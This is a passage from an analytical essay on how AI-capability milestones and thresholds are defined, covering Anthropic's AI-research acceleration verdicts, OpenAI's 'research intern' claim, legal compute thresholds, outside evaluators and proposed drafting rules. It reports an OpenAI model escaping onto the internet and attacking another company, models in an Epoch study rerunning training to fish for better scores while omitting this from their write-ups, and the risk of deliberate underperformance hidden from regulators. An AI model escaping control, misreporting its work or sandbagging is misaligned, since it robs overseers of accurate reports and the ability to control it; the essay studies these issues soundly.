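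(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

The survey also measures opinion, and its respondents work for the company that would take on obligations if the answer were yes. But they use the model every day on the work in question, which no outside test can reproduce.

The April clarification mattered because researchers can become much faster without the company's models improving any faster. An experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power. On the productivity reading, the typical respondent had already reported the required doubling, a 100% gain, in November 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice its earlier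 pace.

Even that estimate was too imprecise to settle the question. METR's main analysis used a version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depended on which models METR could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent models that Anthropic uses internally. The finding covered only tasks that people can specify clearly. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before.

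Anthropic's published verdict changed quickly that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed by 15 July |
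| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

In the private version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that Anthropic should have told the public "roughly two". "Less than two" is true of 1.97, but a reader would think the company was still some way below the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

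Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The two positions are close, since one concerns July and the other November, and the estimates for both dates range from below the threshold to above it.

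Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how the last two verdicts can both be true. Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any model it had observed. The policy reasonably allows this, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration.

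The choice of document may also have mattered, because American law makes a company liable if it leaves a material risk out of a prospectus. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason not to understate this risk to investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 after deciding that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It had not determined that the model could do so. OpenAI took the same approach two months later, treating ChatGPT Agent as High risk for biology without definitive evidence that it was.

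This default shifts the burden of proof. If a company acts only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, then missing evidence counts in favour of release. If it acts unless it can rule the danger out, missing evidence counts against release. Suppose precautions cost *C*, and would prevent harm of *H* if the model has the dangerous capability. With a probability *p* that it does, the precautions are worth taking if

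*pH* > *C*

or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the harm would be 50 times the cost, the company should act whenever it is more than 2% confident that the model has the capability. Demanding proof makes sense only if precautions cost nearly as much as the harm.

The default also changes a developer's incentive to test. A developer has little reason to look for a dangerous capability if obligations apply only after the capability is proven. If the obligations instead apply until the developer rules the capability out, it needs convincing tests to release a model without them, and it remains bound by them when its tests have saturated.

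But "rule out" needs a definition too. One company might rule out a capability if there is a 10% chance that the model has it, while another might insist on 1%. They could report the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. In July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating the model family as High at the time. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI owed the public an explanation if this didn't count as Critical. Another person thought the threshold might require a worse kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. For a newer model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", so it didn't have to settle exactly which exploit would prove them.

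An announcement that OpenAI can't rule out a Critical capability doesn't show that the model has it. A forecasting question about whether a model "reaches Critical" therefore needs to specify whether such an announcement counts.

Anthropic's policy has shifted the burden of proof in both directions. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the threshold. The 2026 policy counts the AI research threshold as met only if "we determine" that it is. Under that rule, Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but automation need only be a plausible cause. Under the 2024 default, an estimate of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2 would surely have been too close to rule out reaching the threshold.

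### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly avoided defining dangerous capabilities. They use proxy thresholds, lines drawn on something easy to measure in place of the capability itself.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
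| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

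An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Developers plan their training compute months ahead, so they can tell whether they will exceed the threshold before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on a capability test. Compute has also been a fair guide to capability, since larger training runs have generally produced better models. The revenue test spares universities and start-ups, which couldn't easily pay for compliance staff.

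The compute test becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed line with ordinary models. When the EU adopted 10²⁵, few models exceeded it, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. At the same time, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability below the line. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it halves six times in four years, so matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take only

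10²⁵ / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³

which is far below the EU's line. Compute can also put models in the wrong order. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI used less of it to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5, because it had shifted effort to later stages of training that needed less compute.

Under a revenue threshold, a well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model before selling anything and avoid the heavier duties. Inflation also gradually lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. The bill he signed a year later still uses a size test, but its duties are lighter, so a badly placed threshold does less harm.

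The laws also differ in how officials can update them. The European Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. This is a good design because the threshold only affects who has to argue the case. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's legislature first passed a test based on spending $100 million on training compute, but before the law took effect, it agreed with the governor to use revenue instead.

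These proxies determine which companies have duties, but leave most questions about capability to the companies themselves. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and fines them for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Companies have responded by writing compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic notes in its main policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 this way. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to match California's law and the EU's code of practice. It lists risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none named for AI research. Readers therefore can't assume that a state can enforce a promise in a company's main safety policy.

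Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks regulators should target fully closed-loop self-improvement instead of compute. In a fully closed loop, AI builds its successors without human involvement. He argues that companies can automate every well-specified research task and still need people for the work between tasks, and that those people keep the process under control. His target is closer to the actual concern than a count of operations. But legislators would have to define how much human involvement keeps the loop open, and if they did so carelessly, a company could avoid the obligations by having someone approve everything without looking.

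### Evaluators and auditors

Outsiders can examine the evidence and publish an opinion on whether one of these companies has crossed its own threshold, but they cannot rule on it. The terms of their review have improved.

METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they reviewed the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow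 redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company on an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A developer's right to redact an outside assessment can matter as much as a right to veto it. METR studied acceleration at Anthropic from August to late October, with access to unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training metrics and research staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions but had to take most of the reasoning on trust. That is still better than taking the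 company's word, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the word "less", and in May it published a finding that the February risk report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR works by agreement with Anthropic and, unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator, can't have the company penalised. Anthropic's policy requires an external review in some circumstances, but only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and its report has significant redactions, so Anthropic itself determines whether anyone else has to check its conclusion. The November declaration made this rule harder to apply, because Anthropic had met the threshold on the basis of future models while its newest released model had not. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been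 able to request a review on its own initiative, which partly fixes the problem.

Auditors could have firmer legal standing. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reports that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their first auditors before it is settled what those auditors should check.

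Auditing a company's procedures is also different from evaluating its model. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could approve a company that followed every step but reached the wrong verdict about its model. Auditors are most useful for checking what records can show, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. Deciding whether progress has doubled takes people who understand the research, who have often worked for the companies or might want to.

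### The argument for flexible thresholds

There is a strong case for letting a company revise its thresholds, even though doing so repeatedly looks evasive. Nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would prove dangerous. Anthropic's first policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards for early signs of self-replication that turned out not to need them, and enforcing pointless rules wastes money and goodwill that a company could put toward useful ones. Fixed tests can also stop being informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated. If the policy had defined the threshold by a score on those tests, Anthropic would have had to rely on a result that its own researchers no longer believed. METR also found, in its November update on AI research capabilities, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure, so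 the next fixed test might not last long either.

Rigid thresholds can make a company less candid. If a positive finding automatically stops a valuable product, everyone involved has a reason to read the definition narrowly. A company that can respond proportionately can more easily admit that it is close to a threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It may also be that no board would keep a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If the rival's model is already available, holding back a similar one may protect few people.

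The November declaration is the best evidence for flexibility. Under a fixed test of observed progress, Anthropic could have waited for several more models while the estimates moved between 1.5 and 2.8. Because the policy let it consider expected progress, it could declare the threshold met early, with its public share offering days away.

Yet a company that can declare a crossing early can also decline to declare one, and outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from convenience when the evidence is confidential. Flexibility helps most in assessing evidence, and the argument for it is weaker for consequences. Before it knows the result, a company can fix how long it has to publish its reasons, who receives them, and what it must do first after a crossing, because new benchmarks don't change any of these. Anthropic hadn't done this for the pace of its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans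 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap scheduled a policy on the speed of development for mid-January, about two months after the company declared the threshold met.

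## Rules for drafting a milestone, with a worked example

Anthropic could have set its deadlines and first steps before it knew whether its models had crossed the AI research threshold. Drafters could also have prevented many of the earlier disputes over cars, phone networks and forecasting questions by writing down each decision before anyone had a reason to fight over it.

### Ten drafting rules

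1. Name the construct, and say that the indicators are only signs of it. Otherwise people take a pass for the ability itself, as some expected to do with chess.
2. Fix the system, the harness, the cost and the success rate. GPT-6 Astra had two correct scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness was left open.
3. Date every test or outside definition that the milestone cites, and say who reviews new versions. California's rules cited an edition of J3016 without the sentence that mattered most for Tesla.
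4. Require evidence that outsiders can check, since readers of METR's study of Anthropic had to take most of its reasoning on trust.
5. Name a resolver with no stake in the answer, unlike the Polymarket voters who had bets on the questions they settled.
6. Say what happens if a source disappears, as the Loebner Prize did while a Metaculus question still referred to it.
7. State the milestone's purpose, and settle in advance when the resolver may use it to interpret the wording. Kalshi and its customers had different purposes in mind for the Khamenei market.
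8. Imagine awkward outcomes and decide them beforehand. Nobody had decided whether a dark jacket without a tie was a suit until Zelensky wore one.
9. After a revision, publish the result under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic's log doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 could have met the older security standard.
10. Choose a plain, descriptive name that is hard to sell, and hold advertisements to the same definition. "Full Self-Driving" was neither plain nor accurate.

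A drafter can't follow every rule fully. For example, test tasks have to stay secret until the test is over, so outsiders have to wait to check the evidence.

### OpenAI's two goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* calls the two systems an "automated AI research intern" and a "true automated AI researcher". Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* includes a quote describing the second more fully as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

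The dates are clear, but the phrases don't include a test for whether the milestone has been met. A research intern could be an undergraduate learning to run other people's code or a doctoral student with several publications. An "assistant" also suggests more supervision than an "automated" intern.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including work that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reports that Altman told developers later that month, "We now have an AI research intern". He left out all of the definition's qualifications.

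The October phrases were too loose to make this a clear case of goalpost shifting. The September definition fits "assistant" well but "automated" rather badly. Because the definition came with the verdict, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have chosen it if its models had done worse.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its researchers used the agents. By mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed researchers' tasks, and found that success generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with "under human direction", but those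 tasks are shorter than "a few days".

OpenAI also left out the tasks the classifier was uncertain about. Suppose those were 40% of all tasks, and agents succeeded on 80% of the rest. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if every uncertain task failed, to 88%, if every one succeeded. OpenAI did warn that its methods were preliminary and that some of its figures were hard to interpret.

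The second goal still lacks a precise definition. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI's post describes one that can "work under human supervision". A system could do both if people supervised its choice of questions, but neither description specifies how good the research has to be.

### A first draft under attack

A first attempt at the intern goal might read:

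> By 30 September 2026, OpenAI has an AI research intern, meaning a system that completes at least 80% of well-defined AI research tasks that take a skilled researcher three days, in the judgement of OpenAI's researchers.

This is clearer than the October wording because it includes a date, a task length and a success rate. People could still interpret it in different ways to suit their interests.

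A marketer would start with the tasks. "Well-defined" covers jobs such as making a program run faster, where software can score each attempt automatically, so the marketer would choose mostly those. The draft also sets no limit on retries. If a system has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and its maker counts the best of five independent attempts, the success rate becomes

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

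which is enough to pass. The advertisement would then say "AI research intern", and customers would picture a colleague who learns on the job.

A sceptic would object that somebody else has defined the tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes this complaint about OpenAI's September definition, and the more serious one that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, measured the results and published the grade. The sceptic might then insist that a real researcher has original ideas.

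That demand should be checked against what human experts do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a model to classify 540 AI submissions to a set of research tasks. The model found none whose main component was new to the literature, and the same was true of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. If a sceptic required invention on tasks like these, the experts would fail too.

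Now suppose a law requires OpenAI to pay for outside supervision once it reaches the milestone. Its lawyers would read the same draft as narrowly as possible. The company could have a person approve every experiment, so that the system never "completes" a task by itself. It could divide the work among several models, none of which does the whole task. It could argue that any task with a surprise in it wasn't well-defined, or it could choose not to run the test. The draft also lets the company's own researchers decide whether the milestone has been reached, and many of them may own shares in the company.

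The sceptic, who is worried about hype, and the lawyers, who are worried about cost, could both say that the system "isn't really a researcher". A drafter can't solve this problem by making the standard stricter, because that hinders the marketer but helps the regulated firm.

### The redraft

The redraft replaces "intern" and "researcher" with names that describe the work. An advertiser could still boast about passing "three-day research tasks", but the name wouldn't suggest an employee.

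| | Three-day research tasks | Three-month research projects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a manager could hand over work that now goes to an intern | To find out whether a manager could hand over a question that now goes to a research team |
| System | Any combination of one company's models and software, in the company's best harness | Same |
| Work | 40 unpublished tasks from at least four outside groups, of which 20 have a numerical score and 20 need judgement | 20 questions from unpublished papers by at least ten outside groups |
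| Human help | A written brief and answers to factual questions | The question and a description of the available resources |
| Attempts and cost | One attempt, costing no more than a person's pay and computing for the same task | One attempt, costing no more than the original project |
| Comparison group | Doctoral students in machine learning, working without AI | The authors of the original papers |
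| Cut-off | The students' success rate, on each kind of task separately | Blind reviewers rate the system's paper at least as highly as the original in half the pairs |
| Evidence | Submissions, logs and reviews, which the panel publishes after its verdict | Same |
| Resolver | Five researchers drawn by lot from a public list, without shares, contracts or bets that depend on the answer | Same |
| Deadline | Test by 30 September 2026, verdict within 60 days | Test by 31 March 2028, verdict within 90 days |

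The panel's staff run the tests, so the company can't choose the best of several attempts or add approvals that slow the system down. The students finish first, and the panel publishes their success rate before the system starts. The system must match that rate to meet the milestone, so the cut-off is based on what students can do rather than on an arbitrary number such as 80%.

The wording governs unless it leaves a gap. The panel may then use the stated purpose, but it has to explain which gap it filled and how. It applies these decisions to hard cases:

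- **Approval without comment.** If a person in the company's usual process only clicks "approve", this doesn't count as human help.
- **Advice.** If somebody tells the system that its approach is wrong, the attempt fails.
- **Memorised answers.** If the system could have learned the solution from published work, the panel discards the task and draws a reserve.
- **Refusals.** The panel draws a reserve here as well, since refusing a task doesn't show inability. Two models refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the results as missing.
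- **Misleading reports.** If the system hides failed runs or presents someone else's method as its own, the attempt fails, because a manager would have to check everything again.
- **Successes chosen by the developer.** These don't count. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. That is impressive, but outsiders don't know how many similar attempts failed.

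If too few groups supply tasks, or the company won't take part, the panel reports "untested" rather than "no". A company may not advertise an untested system as having passed, but a regulator using the same test treats the system as having passed until the company shows otherwise. A regulator should also reverse the decision on misleading reports, because a capable system that misreports its work needs more supervision, and the misreporting shouldn't free its maker from a duty.

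Even a careful cut-off leaves room for luck. Suppose the students succeed on 80% of both kinds of task, so the system has to complete at least 16 of each 20. A system that is exactly as good as the students would pass each half about 63% of the time, and both halves only

0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40

or 40% of the time, if the results are independent. One with a true success rate of 90% on both would pass about 92% of the time. One that managed only 60% of the tasks needing judgement would pass that half about 5% of the time, however well it did on the others. The test is therefore good at excluding a system that can only optimise scores, but it may fail a borderline one. The panel should publish both success rates and their confidence intervals as well as the verdict.

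Anyone who writes this definition in December 2026 already knows a good deal about the models of that September. The definition can't be used to show that OpenAI broke a promise made in October 2025, and a fair report would also give the result under OpenAI's wording. There is still time to agree on the terms for the 2028 goal before anyone knows the result.

### Three studies of automated research

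No one has run either version of the redraft's test. Three studies from 2026 each tested part of the same ability, and their main findings seem to conflict.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's InnovationEval | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Eight open-ended tasks with a numerical score | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | Answer the main questions of two unpublished papers |
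| AI systems | 20 models, of which Claude Opus 5.5 did best | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, with one project repeated on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resources | 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU credits |
| Human comparison | The best of at least two experts on each task | A method from a recent human paper | The papers' original authors, who graded the results |
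| Result | Matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol and none for Fable 5 | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure the choice of experiments separately from the ability to program. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave instructions to the same coding model. Opus 5.5 would typically take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so the redraft's cost limit would hardly restrict the model.

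This is good evidence that the best models would pass on the 20 scored tasks, since the experts were more experienced than interns. It is weaker evidence about the other 20. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

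*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique without internet access, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method neither model had seen. On a generous reading, one of the models, Sol, achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement.

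Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Under the redraft, both attempts would fail because their reports were misleading, even if their methods had been better. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score, but it had probably memorised details of the SDPO paper, so the panel would discard that result. The study used only one research problem, and inventing a successful training method is closer to a three-month project than a three-day task.

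Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closest to the test for projects. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each left more than half of its model-use budget unspent.

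The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the redraft requires blind reviewers. The researchers also helped the agents. They repaired a fault in the harness, which the redraft would allow, but they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Two rejections are a small sample, but they are more convincing because the agents had this help. A repeat of one project with Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced similar failures.

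The studies are therefore compatible. By the autumn of 2026, AI could improve a known score very efficiently, but models from earlier that year were poor at deciding what would count as an answer to an open question. The first goal was probably met under OpenAI's September definition, because "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" requires little more than improving a known score. The redraft's three-day milestone is untested. AI would probably pass it on scored tasks, but a pass is doubtful on tasks that need judgement. The models in the studies were still some way short of the three-month milestone.

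These results don't show what OpenAI's best system could do on 6 September, because the top model on TasteVal came from Anthropic, Kirgis and colleagues used an Anthropic model for their main runs, and OpenAI may have had stronger models than Sol and Astra. Readers could easily mistake a verdict on "AI research" in general for a verdict on one company's claim, so the redraft requires all the components to come from the same company.

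### Rules, standards and the cost of precision

A precise test can miss much of what people care about. Interns learn a team's habits over a summer, notice when an instruction makes no sense, and sometimes become good researchers. The redraft measures none of this because three-day tasks are too short.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model didn't know how they would score its work and had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and 0.54 is a lower bound because the experts hadn't worked under the messy conditions. Still, a model could look slightly better than an expert on a clean test partly because somebody else had defined success.

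The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave a useful account of this choice in 1992. He distinguished rules from standards by when somebody settles their content. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because a legislature settles what is too fast before anyone drives. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court settles it afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and to predict. If a rule costs *F* more to write and saves *s* each time somebody has to work out what it means, it is cheaper when

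*n* > *F*/*s*

where *n* is the number of times somebody has to do so.

A precise rule can be worth drafting instead of a looser standard, even though a panel applies the milestone only once, because everybody who bets, invests or plans around the milestone has to interpret it before the panel does. If better drafting costs $50,000 and saves each person an hour worth $50, the savings exceed the cost once more than 1,000 people use the definition. Metaculus's two AGI questions each attracted more than 1,000 people.

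Kaplow's account also shows that a precise rule needn't be simple. It can have many exceptions, as long as somebody settles them in advance. The redraft uses rules for the procedure and a standard for part of the judgement. Graders have to apply that standard when they read the research, because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes it acceptable.

This combination can still pass the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant would know how the panel will vote, so a question about its published verdict has a clear answer. Metaculus staff could look up the verdict well within the 15 minutes that the site's guidance for question writers allows for settling a question. Forecasters would have to predict the graders as well as the technology, but they could study the human results and the panel's earlier decisions first.

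A precise question can also depend on the wrong person's judgement. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own research-automation thresholds by late 2027. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon lists those thresholds as "not reached", so a future report would make the question easy to settle. But the 30% combines the chance that the models become capable enough with the chance that Google says so.

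### Gaming the test and capturing the panel

Companies will train for any test that matters, as Goodhart's law suggests. Keeping the tasks secret helps for a while, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn don't release TasteVal's. But InnovationEval became much less useful for testing new models before Epoch had finished writing it up, because newer training data probably included the SDPO paper. The redraft avoids this by using new unpublished work each time and releasing it only after the verdict.

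A company could still train its system on thousands of similar tasks. That matters less here than with an Atari game or a fixed exam, because a system that learned to do varied, unfamiliar research well would have most of the ability being tested. Training for a test does the most damage when a system can easily pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A greater danger is that a regulated company deliberately makes its system do worse. Checking the logs may reveal this, but a capable system might hide it well, so a regulator should compare the result with what the company's own researchers use the system for.

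Panels have a different weakness, because qualified members often have ties to the companies or have already taken a public position. Kirgis and colleagues were open about this. Before the experiments, they asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and the median prediction was 30%. Two members of the team acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular view of self-improving AI, which could influence their work. They want people who disagree with them to help run future studies.

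The redraft's panel could publish its members' predictions in the same way. It should also write down its criteria for acceptable work before it sees any submissions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that in a study of two unpublished papers, the authors graded the agents' attempts only after the submissions existed, which leaves a grader more room to find reasons for a verdict afterwards.

Mixing human work in with the system's helps more than either measure. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer never accepted the agents' papers in about fifteen rounds. Human experts rejected the papers too, but this agreement doesn't show that the reviewer had good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with them as well. If a panel grades the students' work along with the system's, without knowing who produced each piece, it can't easily fail only the system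 out of hostility to AI. The students' results will also show whether the panel is too generous or too harsh to everyone.

Forty tasks that each take a student three days add up to 120 working days, before grading. A small forecasting tournament couldn't afford this and should use a simpler milestone with a narrower name. The expense is small for a company that spends billions on training, whether the company adopts the milestone itself or a law applies it to the company.

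### Lines or continuous measures

The hardest objection to answer is that a milestone discards information. If the pass mark is 16 of 20 tasks, a system that completes 15 fails and one that completes 16 passes, though the difference may be luck. A continuous measure records steady improvement without creating a single moment for people to celebrate or deny.

Researchers have several measures to choose from. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 on how far AI automates it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use one of two models while they made a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Companies care directly about this kind of speed-up,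 but the pilot has measured it on only one task so far.

Continuous measures can also show progress that a yes-or-no result would hide. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models earned 65% of the marks on Epoch's work tasks. In Hong's later test, even the two leading models on Epoch's general capabilities index fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. The first result suggests that AI may already save a lot of time, while the second is a reason for managers not to leave it to do the work alone.

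But people can argue over the choice of a continuous measure as easily as over a threshold. TasteVal produces two such measures from the same runs. The models' compute efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. If both trends continued for a year, efficiency would grow 16-fold and quality only about 1.8-fold, so a promoter and a sceptic could each support their case with an accurate graph.

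Graphs of progress can also miss a real advance. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, has tracked progress well for years. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Graphs are also subject to Goodhart's law, just as fixed thresholds are. Lorica, citing Anthropic, says a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

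Some decisions also need a threshold. A bet has to pay somebody, and a company has to know when it must report to a regulator. In these cases, it is sensible to publish the continuous results and set the threshold on them in advance. Legislators can also make the consequences gradual. A company just below a threshold that brings $50 million in costs might spend almost that much to stay there. Splitting those costs across five thresholds of $10 million each gives the company much less to gain from disputing any one of them, and a mistake about one threshold does less harm.

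OpenAI publishes some continuous measures of its own progress and says it will refine them. It could keep reporting the August 2026 versions alongside any new ones, so that readers can see how a change of method affected the trend. It has until March 2028 to say which results would show that it doesn't have an automated researcher.
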